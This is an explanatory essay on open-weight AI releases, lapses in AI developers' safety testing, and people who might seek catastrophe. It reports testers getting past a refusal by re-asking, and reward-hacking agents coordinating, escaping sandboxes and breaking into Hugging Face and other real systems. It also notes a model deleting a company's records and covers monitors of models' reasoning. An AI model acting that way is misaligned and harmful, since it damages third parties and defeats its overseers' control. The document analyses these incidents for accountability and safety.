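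A developer can train an open model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often train it to comply. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal without retraining the model, by asking a few more times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped British and American government testers with offensive hacking without objecting.

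Running such a model takes good equipment, but far less than training one. Meta's largest open model fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

### How a free copy affects the race

Rivals can adapt a published model instead of training one from scratch, or train a smaller model on its answers, which is called distillation. This saves them time and money and puts pressure on whoever is ahead.

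Suppose a company spends $6 billion developing a model, which earns $1 billion a month until a free model of similar quality appears. The company profits by $6 billion if that takes 12 months, but loses $2 billion if it takes four. It could respond by releasing a better model sooner, which speeds up the field, or by spending less on the next one, which slows the field down.

Open models put pressure on prices. According to AISI, tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to Chinese open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the best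 of these models can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

Free models don't yet seem to have made the leading developers spend less. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, and investors gave it more money than ever in November. As long as free models don't cause the leaders to cut spending, they probably speed up the field overall.

### The unilateralist's curse

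A single developer can publish a model that nearly every other developer has decided is too dangerous to publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everybody and can each take an action that affects everybody. If each acts on their own judgement, the group takes the action too often, because the person who most overestimates its benefits decides for all of them.

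Suppose that releasing a certain model would be harmful, and that each of n developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it to be safe. The chance that they all judge correctly is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is about 40% for ten developers and 64% for twenty, although each of them is right 95% of the time.

Real developers' judgements aren't independent, because they read the same research and use many of the same tests. If they all relied entirely on one test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release would stay at 5% however many developers there were. The middle column below is based on a 2% chance that a shared mistake misleads everyone, and otherwise about a 3% chance that each developer makes a mistake of its own.

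| Developers | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes | Identical judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 16% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 28% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 47% | 5% |

Developers can also learn from each other's decisions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the curse to an auction, where the other bidders' lower valuations suggest that the winner may have paid too much. A developer that is about to publish should likewise ask why nobody else has. Suppose a release initially seemed as likely to be harmful as safe, and developers misjudge 5% of harmful releases and 5% of safe ones. If one developer judges the release safe and another independently judges it harmful, the chance of harm is still 50%. If two others independently judge it harmful, the chance rises to 95%.

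A developer can learn about the danger of releasing weights from others' restraint only if it knows why they held back. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, so they would have a reason to keep the weights private even if publishing them were safe. A newcomer therefore can't learn much about the danger from their decision not to publish. Once one developer has published, the others may conclude that their own release would add little harm, or take a few months without incident as proof that there was no danger.

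Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position be more willing to conform to the group. They could discuss the decision first, vote on it, or defer to the others, as Effective Altruism Concepts suggests. But a rule like this can block good releases. If any one of ten developers could veto a beneficial model, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the group would block it about 40% of the time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The case for the principle is much stronger when a mistake would be both very harmful and impossible to undo, which is true of some model releases but not most.

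### Why developers publish

The curse affects even developers who care only about the common good. Real developers also have other reasons to publish, which can make them less careful about the risk.

One reason developers release model weights is to weaken a rival's paid product. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay in Favor of Open Source* quotes Meta's chief executive explaining in 2024 that selling access to AI models "isn't our business model", so giving Llama away didn't reduce Meta's revenue as it would a closed developer's. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reports the suspicion that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field. Zuckerberg also resented the fees and restrictions that other companies' platforms imposed on Meta, and didn't want to depend on such platforms again for AI. Similar reasoning could apply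 to Xiaomi, which makes most of its money from phones, appliances and cars.

Free models also attract developers, who may build products on them and later pay for related services. DeepSeek's licences let anyone host its models and charge for access. But a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to Meta's model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Meta can therefore attract small developers without helping a large cloud company compete with it.

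National standing is another reason to release weights. Most of the best open models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority or it will cede the worldwide market to China. Zuckerberg has cited the same rivalry in asking for looser rules on training data and distillation. Mistral can offer European governments and businesses an alternative to American and Chinese models, and they may trust it more if they can run it on their own computers.

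Some developers believe in open science. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that publishing was more a cultural practice than a commercial one, and that it earned the company respect. He also thought it made DeepSeek more attractive to work for, so publishing served the company's interests as well as his beliefs.

*The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay for Meta, argues mainly from the fear that a few companies will have too much power. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity, where everyone could use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

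The lawyer example works because in court each side's lawyer can answer the other's, but having an AI that understands viruses doesn't make someone immune to a virus that somebody else makes. Publishing weights also doesn't distribute chips. A person with two desktop computers can run one copy of a model, while a large company can run many copies of a better one. Open weights would make it harder for a few companies to control who may use AI at all, but those companies could still have most of the power it brings.

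### Meta's changing position

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". That year he also said that a large enough change in what models could do might make it irresponsible to release them. A year later he put more emphasis on this, citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

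Meta also had commercial reasons to change course. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the change to the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025. Meta then formed an expensive new team, which kept its first models closed. In August 2026 the company returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. In October it released Muse Spark Open, a version of the model that had been its most advanced in August.

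If danger was the main reason for caution in 2025, we would expect Meta to be even more cautious with the more capable models of 2026, unless its safeguards had greatly improved. Meta says it gave the open model extra safety training and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. It also plans to let its independent directors approve the safety criteria. But Meta published the weights before the full evaluation report, so outsiders who found a mistake would be too late to stop the release.

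Meta's conduct fits a commercial explanation fairly well, since a company that is behind has less to lose by giving a model away. This fit doesn't show that Zuckerberg is insincere in his concern about concentrated power. But if Meta takes the lead, his beliefs will conflict with its commercial interests, and whether it keeps releasing its models will be better evidence of which matters more.

### How far open models trail closed ones

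Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding when a closed model first performed as well as the best open model does now. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, and AISI published its first estimate in July 2026.

| Estimate | What it measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, from many tests | 3 months |
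| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, from many tests | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability, from several tests | 6–7 months |

AISI's simulated attacks are closer than its short tasks to what a real attacker does. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. But AISI has fewer simulations than short tasks, so it treats the simulations as weaker evidence. They also have no active defenders.

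It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so its July figure suggested that open models were catching up. Epoch's later figure is higher, but it comes from different tests. Epoch's estimate of the gap in general capability also grew slightly.

We also can't tell from these numbers when an open model will match today's best closed one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index. That matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. In hacking, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat them.

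The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model learns to find a new kind of software flaw in January and open models can do it in July, companies have six months to use the closed model to repair their systems. That may be enough for a browser, which updates itself, but many hospitals and power stations take much longer to update.

### The case for open release

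Publishing weights gives outside researchers direct access to a model's weights, which many founders said they needed their own company to get. Some safety research requires this access, including part of AISI's work. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims without its permission. A developer could instead give vetted researchers private access, but it could then choose who scrutinizes its model.

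Open models are only partly like open-source software, though their defenders often compare the two. Many people can inspect and repair open-source software, but nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code, and a repaired model doesn't replace the copies that attackers already have.

Open models can also make society more resilient. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company couldn't use the leading closed models to defend itself because their developers had restricted cybersecurity work, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital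 can adapt. The incident does show that restrictions on closed models can hurt defenders, but closed developers could fix much of that by giving trusted defenders fuller access in advance.

People in poorer countries may be able to use advanced AI at $0.28 a task but not at $12.50. A university or clinic that runs its own copy also keeps its data private, and no foreign company can withdraw the model. These benefits are largest for ordinary work such as translation, teaching and programming. Publishing models that are a year or two old would provide many of these benefits at much less risk than publishing the most capable model available.

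People on both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic published a report in September arguing that GLM-5.3 creates a major risk of cyberattacks, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants more American open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Anthropic loses customers to free models, and Nvidia can sell chips to whoever runs them. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks many of the industry's safety concerns are genuine but sees a conflict of interest.

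Secrecy may also make companies race harder, because a lead that nobody can copy is worth more. RAND's model supports this. In the earlier example, a company that hurried alone gained 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2 and lost 1. If free copies cut the value of first place from 10 to 5, the gain falls to 0.25 × (5 − 2) = 0.75. That is less than the loss of 1, so if both companies are careful, neither has a reason to start hurrying.

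Publishing weights lets rivals see exactly how capable a developer is, which usually makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Free copies can reduce the value of being first, but only if a lead of a few months isn't decisive. A developer that expects recursive self-improvement may think a four-month lead is enough to win permanently, so free copies of its previous model would give it little reason to slow down.

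## Carelessness and self-deception inside organisations

Developers who keep their weights private can still let a dangerous model loose on other people's computers by mistake. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside organisations during tests of how well the models could hack. Nobody at these companies seems to have intended this.

Carelessness raises catastrophic risk by delaying safeguards or leading people to rely on ones that don't work. It doesn't usually make a capability arrive sooner. An organisation can become careless gradually, through decisions that each seemed reasonable to the people who made them.

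### Testing that can't keep up

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and its testers have a 20% chance of finding it each week. After 12 weeks, the chance they have missed it is 0.8¹², or about 7%. If a deadline cuts the testing to one week, that chance rises to 80%.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, which had once given testers months, was now giving some only days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This could be true. If automation raised the weekly chance of finding the flaw to 90%, one week would be almost as good as 12 weeks at the old rate. But it is hard to automate a test for a problem nobody has thought of.

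Testing can also fall behind without pressure from a release date. Anthropic trains its models partly in practice environments, where software scores a model's attempts at a task. If an environment is flawed, a model can score well by cheating, and training then teaches it to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings as false alarms.

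To see what bad environments could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 training environments that made cheating possible. In simulations, this model attacked computer systems outside its test, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when that would earn a higher score from the software grading it. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same hacking simulations behaved as badly. So poor checking can make a model more dangerous, as well as letting an existing danger go unnoticed.

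How much Anthropic was at fault depends on what it did once staff knew that checking had fallen behind. Carrying on without a very good reason would have been reckless. The month-long freeze supports the milder grade of negligence, though a harsher critic could ask why the company let production get ahead of checking.

### Warnings that come to seem normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in January 1986 when seals in a booster rocket failed, and seven people died. Engineers knew that hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came home safely, and people at NASA and its contractor came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied why NASA went ahead with the launch, called this the normalisation of deviance.

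A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If each flight had a 5% chance of ending in disaster, there would still be about a 60% chance of ten safe flights in a row.

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the world's open models. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
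|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission and left messages for one another | An internal team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service they had taken over | Staff shut the service down and closed the holes they had found |
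| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet | Staff had restarted the tests on the 7th |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet noticed |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | OpenAI investigated an alert on the 19th, found the link to Hugging Face on the 20th and announced it on the 21st |

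AI agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its code.

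Bad test design contributed to the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and some had learned in training that breaking the rules could earn a reward.

The purpose of the test may also have made the warnings easier to dismiss, because people who have asked a model to hack tend to see signs of hacking as evidence that the test is working. OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

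The argument for calling this negligence is that the staff who restarted the tests thought they had fixed the problem. They had closed the holes they knew about, withdrawn the agents' passwords and reported the software flaw to the software's maker. The agents then escaped through another flaw nobody had known about. OpenAI also maintains that the leaders handling the July problem didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

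The argument that OpenAI was reckless rests on how much its staff collectively knew. One team saw agents reach the internet in May, on-call staff found the message board in June, and by 5 July responders knew that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal service. Two days later the company restarted the tests without its best monitoring.

Recklessness requires somebody to be aware of the risk, and OpenAI says no single leader had put all of this together. American courts have sometimes combined what a company's employees know and attributed it to the company. One did so in 1987 when it upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. Otherwise a company could avoid blame by keeping its staff from talking to one another. The individuals were probably negligent rather than reckless, but the restart brought OpenAI as a whole close to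 recklessness.

The same reasoning applies to another case, in which an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. Negligence fits best if nobody expected an agent to act so far outside its task. That excuse would be much weaker for anything that happened after July, because by then OpenAI knew its agents could do this.

OpenAI has since required monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing where its more capable models can use tools. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. NASA made the same mistake with *Challenger*, when engineers who wanted to delay the launch felt they had to prove that it was unsafe to fly.

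### Tests run by a contractor

Developers often hire other firms to test their models, partly because outsiders can build a wider range of tests and may be more independent. But when two organisations share a job, each can leave an important check to the other.

Irregular, a security company, built hacking tests for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because the two companies had misunderstood each other. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew this until late July.

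Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It found three incidents, contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on the 27th, and told the public on the 30th. In one incident, a model got into a real company's database. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

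In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then ran a much larger search and found no other cases as serious, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. If a test has three safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail together only once in a thousand tests. But if the contractor and the client share a false belief about the network, several safeguards can fail for the same reason. Anthropic has admitted that it was relying largely on a single safeguard, the correct set-up of the test.

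It also had little chance of noticing the problem afterwards. The first three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. Before July it generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. If it had picked 1% of these runs at random, the chance of including any of the six would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

Even a company that checked a 10% sample of its runs would have missed all six failures slightly more often than not. To catch failures this rare, a company has to monitor nearly every run.

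Anthropic had been working hard on security at the time. In the spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Anthropic says it overlooked tests in this effort, especially those run by other companies. A test containing only fictional targets may have looked harmless compared with the systems that hold customers' data or the models' weights.

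Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from two of Irregular's other clients, Meta and OpenAI, also compromised outside organisations during its tests. Irregular traced Meta's incident to the same problem as Anthropic's, according to ComplexDiscovery. Irregular emphasised that none of this was a "sandbox escape" and that it had no "current open issues". Google has reported a similar event in an Irregular test. Several rival companies had the same blind spot because they relied on one specialist.

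In their defence, Anthropic and Meta had hired a specialist and had reason to think its tests were sealed. Anthropic also found its incidents without waiting for a victim to complain. But both companies were testing models' ability to break into computers, and a careful company would have made sure the models couldn't reach any real ones. Hiring a contractor doesn't remove that duty. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it has approached the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

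Negligence fits Anthropic and Irregular, and probably Meta, though less is known about its case. It would fit Google too if Google also trusted the contractor's set-up without checking it. A charge of recklessness would need evidence that somebody knew the network was open. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and complained that Anthropic didn't answer.

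Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before every run that the test is sealed, confirm that its tasks can be solved, and watch for trouble during the run. These steps would not prevent every accident. When AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, the model took unauthorised actions there.

### Believing what suits the work

People can also miss a danger because they would rather not see it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest that some AI developers wear "blinders" that let them see themselves as good people doing good. Money, a desire for power or a flattering self-image could lead people to notice the evidence that favours their work and overlook the rest. They offer this as one of several possible influences, along with profit and national rivalry.

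In a 1990 review, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't simply believe whatever they like. They need reasons they think would convince a neutral observer, so they search harder for reasons that support the conclusion they want. In one of her experiments, women read an article claiming that caffeine was bad for women's health. Those who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than those who consumed little. There was no such difference among men, whom the article gave no reason to worry.

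Intelligent people may be especially good at finding reasons to believe what suits them. An AI developer can point to careless rivals, diseases that need curing, or safety research that requires a powerful model. Some of these arguments are good, and a person can have a selfish motive for believing something true. So evidence of motivated reasoning is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but doesn't refute it.

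Anthropic's first account of its incidents may be an example. In July, the company described them as closer to an operational failure than a problem with its models, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped attacking once it identified its target as real.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers reran the newest model from earlier points in the same test, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by luck. Anthropic also disclosed that another model had deleted a real company's records, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

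The company says it made the mistake because it was rushing to tell the public, and it accepts that it shouldn't have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Haste may be the whole explanation. A company determined to deceive itself would also have been unlikely to publish a correction that made its models look worse.

The direction of mistakes can help distinguish motivated reasoning from ordinary error, which should sometimes make things look worse than they are. In these cases, all three mistakes erred towards reassurance: OpenAI's on-call staff let a dangerous test continue, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed accurate warnings, and Anthropic's first account was too favourable to its models.

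But this is a biased sample. If an overcautious reviewer stops a harmless test, there is no incident and the public never hears about it. We would need a record of all such decisions, including the needless stops, to know whether staff lean towards reassurance.

Self-deception also complicates blame. A developer who sincerely sees no danger is negligent at worst. But one who suspects a serious problem and avoids checking for fear of what they would find is reckless, unless they have a good reason.

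### The companies' defence and their critics

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed what had happened and invited outside investigators. Nolan (2026) reports that both also paused some training. The companies point out that they run these tests to find out what a model can do before they release it, and that leaving the usual safeguards on would hide some of those abilities. Delangue, of Hugging Face, accepted that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

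This defence has some merit. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, so OpenAI's openness benefited others. If companies expect only punishment for admitting an accident, they will have less reason to look for the next one.

Critics reply that the companies should have caught the problems much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals. Casar sees no evidence that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught its incidents if OpenAI hadn't spoken up first.

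Some former employees argue that safety was short of resources long before the break-in. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, and he was describing events two years before the break-in, but his complaint is consistent with how OpenAI handled monitoring. The company had already built monitoring software that could have caught its agents, but the software wasn't running on these tests, and OpenAI did not devote much more computing power to monitoring until after the attack. It has not said that cost was the reason the software wasn't running.

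The outside investigations have limits as well. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused mainly on 7–13 July. They took no payment and report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. But their agreement did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. They could therefore explain what the agents did much better than why staff had let the test continue in June, for which the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account.

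METR wants future investigators to be able to interview staff, read complete records, search the training data and run the models, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has agreed to much of this for its own incidents. METR has at least eight weeks, can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and can speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. So it could ask them whether anyone had noticed the open network before July.

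## People who would cause catastrophe on purpose

Unlike the staff who restarted OpenAI's hacking tests, who didn't want anyone to get hurt, a few people want mass death, and some have tried to cause it. Acting purposely is the highest level of culpability in the Model Penal Code, but these people have done very little to speed up AI.

In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) complained that people who study human extinction had hardly discussed who might cause it, deliberately or by accident.

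### Who would press the button

Torres, who would later criticise the TESCREAL ideologies, tried to fill this gap in two papers published in 2018. They define an omnicidal actor as anyone who would press a button that instantly killed every human being. Pressing a button takes no skill or money, so this thought experiment separates what people want from what they can do. It also rules out most terrorists. Rebels who want to free their country, for example, would gain nothing by killing everyone who lives there.

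Torres describes four kinds of people who might pass the test.

| Type | Why they might press the button | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic believers | They think this world has to end before a better one can begin | James Ellison, who led an American militia called the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord |
| Some negative utilitarians | They think only preventing suffering matters, and the dead don't suffer | A few philosophers, but no known violent group |
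| Radical environmentalists | They think the Earth would be better off without us | The Gaia Liberation Front, which favoured a disease that would kill only humans |
| Individuals full of rage | They hate humanity for reasons of their own | Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine High School killers, who wrote of wanting to kill mankind |

Torres adds two hypothetical types, hostile aliens and a superintelligent AI with the wrong values. Torres's list is narrower than Pistono and Yampolskiy's, which includes ordinary companies as well as doomsday cults. It also leaves out most people who would welcome AI as our successor, because pressing the button wouldn't leave a successor.

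### How well real people fit the types

Some of the people who sound most like they want to kill everyone might not do it, even if they could. Ellison thought Christ would return after a race war between white Europeans and everybody else. Killing both sides at once would have prevented his side from winning that war.

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) gives several similar examples. A radical environmental group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself by pressing a button if it would kill millions of people, which is a small fraction of humanity. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial civilisation but not the human species.

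These people could still cause a catastrophe, but their goals affect which weapons they would choose. A group that plans to repopulate the Earth needs a weapon it can survive, so an AI that nobody can control would be a poor choice.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the most famous example of a group that supposedly wanted to end the world. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, Aum wanted to start an apocalyptic war from which its leader would emerge as a new Christ. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members in and out of prison, thought instead that they expected others to start a nuclear war and hoped to survive it, rebuild the world and hold power in Japan.

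Juergensmeyer's interviewees had a reason to make their plans sound less murderous, and ordinary members may not have known what their leaders intended. But in both accounts, the cult's leaders expected some of their own side to survive.

The religious historian Justin Meggitt warned in 2020 that the label "apocalyptic terrorist" is misleading. Groups such as ISIS adjust how much they talk about the end of the world as their fortunes change, partly to attract recruits, keep members or strengthen their bargaining position. If the police judged groups by this talk, they would waste time on many that had no wish to kill everyone. They might also monitor peaceful believers, which Kallenborn and Ackerman recognise as a problem for religious freedom.

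Looking for people who talk about killing everyone will also miss those who want to do it but keep quiet. The philosopher Simon Knutsson made this point about a list of people who had expressed omnicidal urges.

He also noted that negative utilitarianism may not be the only moral theory with this problem. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, so their theory might require replacing humanity with happier beings. But a theory's supporters may reject some of its implications. When the philosopher R. N. Smart described a "benevolent world-exploder" in 1958, he meant it as an objection to negative utilitarianism.

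Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. But it is very hard for one person to do this alone, and few ideologies could persuade a group to help. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists' ambition to cause existential harm has "vastly outweighed their capability", and that the danger is extremely low in the near to medium term. They base this judgement on past cases and possible methods, not a systematic search of the world's violent groups, and they call it preliminary.

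### Many weak actors and a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask in *Who Should We Fear More* whether the greater biological danger comes from many people with few resources or a few people with many. They treat an attack as a chain of steps, from thinking of a method to spreading the harm around the world, and the attacker must succeed at every step.

In their model, weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones, but a powerful actor is more likely to pass each step. Suppose 10,000 individuals each have a 10% chance of passing each of five steps, while ten well-resourced groups each have a 70% chance. The expected numbers of successful attacks are

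10,000 × 0.1⁵ = 0.1 for the individuals

10 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 1.7 for the groups

The groups would cause about 17 times as many successful attacks as the individuals, even though there are a thousand times as many individuals. This supports Kemp's view that large institutions are the main danger.

AI could change this by making some steps easier. The next table shows what happens if AI makes one or two of the steps certain to succeed for everybody.

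| Steps that can still fail | Expected successes by individuals | Expected successes by groups | Individuals' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 6% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.4 | 29% |
| 3 | 10 | 3.4 | 74% |

Each step that AI removes makes the individuals ten times as dangerous but the groups only about 1.4 times as dangerous, because the groups would probably have completed that step anyway. *Who Should We Fear More* reports the same pattern, with weak actors quickly overtaking powerful ones as the number of steps falls.

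How much AI adds to the danger depends heavily on which step it makes easier. If someone has a 50% chance at each of four steps and a one-in-1,000 chance at the fifth, making one of the easier steps certain only doubles their chance of success, while raising the hardest step to one in ten multiplies it by 100. Developers should worry most about help with the step that stops nearly everyone. A model can answer many questions about the easier steps without adding much danger.

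The calculation above also treats all 10,000 individuals as equally able. Suppose instead that 100 of them are experts with a 50% chance at each step, and the other 9,900 have slightly less than a 10% chance, so that the average is still 10%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to about 3.2, almost entirely because of the experts. One expert who wants to cause a catastrophe may therefore be more dangerous than many amateurs who want the same.

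The biggest uncertainty is how many powerful groups would try to cause a catastrophe. The example assumes ten, but governments and companies capable of such an attack normally want to survive, so the real number may be lower. If only one group tried, the expected number of successes would be about 0.17, not much more than the 0.1 for individuals. We need to know about both motives and power, so neither Torres's list nor Kemp's argument is enough by itself.

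Hacking already provides some evidence that AI is helping weaker actors catch up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A lone political activist, several criminals and a state spy each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In one case, criminals went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic now thinks investigators can infer little about who was behind an attack from its sophistication.

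Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. Hacking also takes place entirely on computers, while someone trying to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a chatbot can't supply all of these.

### Exploiting AI and speeding it up

People who use AI to attack others don't usually make it develop faster. A murderous cult may do great harm in the months before safeguards catch up with a dangerous capability, but the capability arrived sooner because companies wanted to sell the model.

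ChaosGPT is an early example. An anonymous programmer created it in April 2023 by giving Auto-GPT goals that included destroying humanity. Auto-GPT was a free program that let OpenAI's language models set their own tasks and carry them out one after another. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons, posted about a Soviet nuclear bomb on Twitter and tried unsuccessfully to recruit another AI agent.

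ChaosGPT was harmless, and its creator may have been joking. But somebody gave an AI agent this goal almost as soon as it was possible, which suggests that developers can't assume nobody will try. Someone who repeated the experiment in 2026 could use a far more capable one, such as the open model that attacked Firefox in Epoch AI's test.

Anyone who steals a model can affect the pace of AI more directly. A thief with the weights of a closed model could run it without the developer's safeguards, and a rival company could use them to skip months of work. The developer's lead would then shrink, leaving it less time to spend on safety. According to WDBO, Anthropic's misuse report includes an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy a model's capabilities into another model through distillation, which doesn't require stealing the weights. People who do this probably want a competitive product,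 but a cheap copy with weak safeguards could also help someone who wants to cause a catastrophe.

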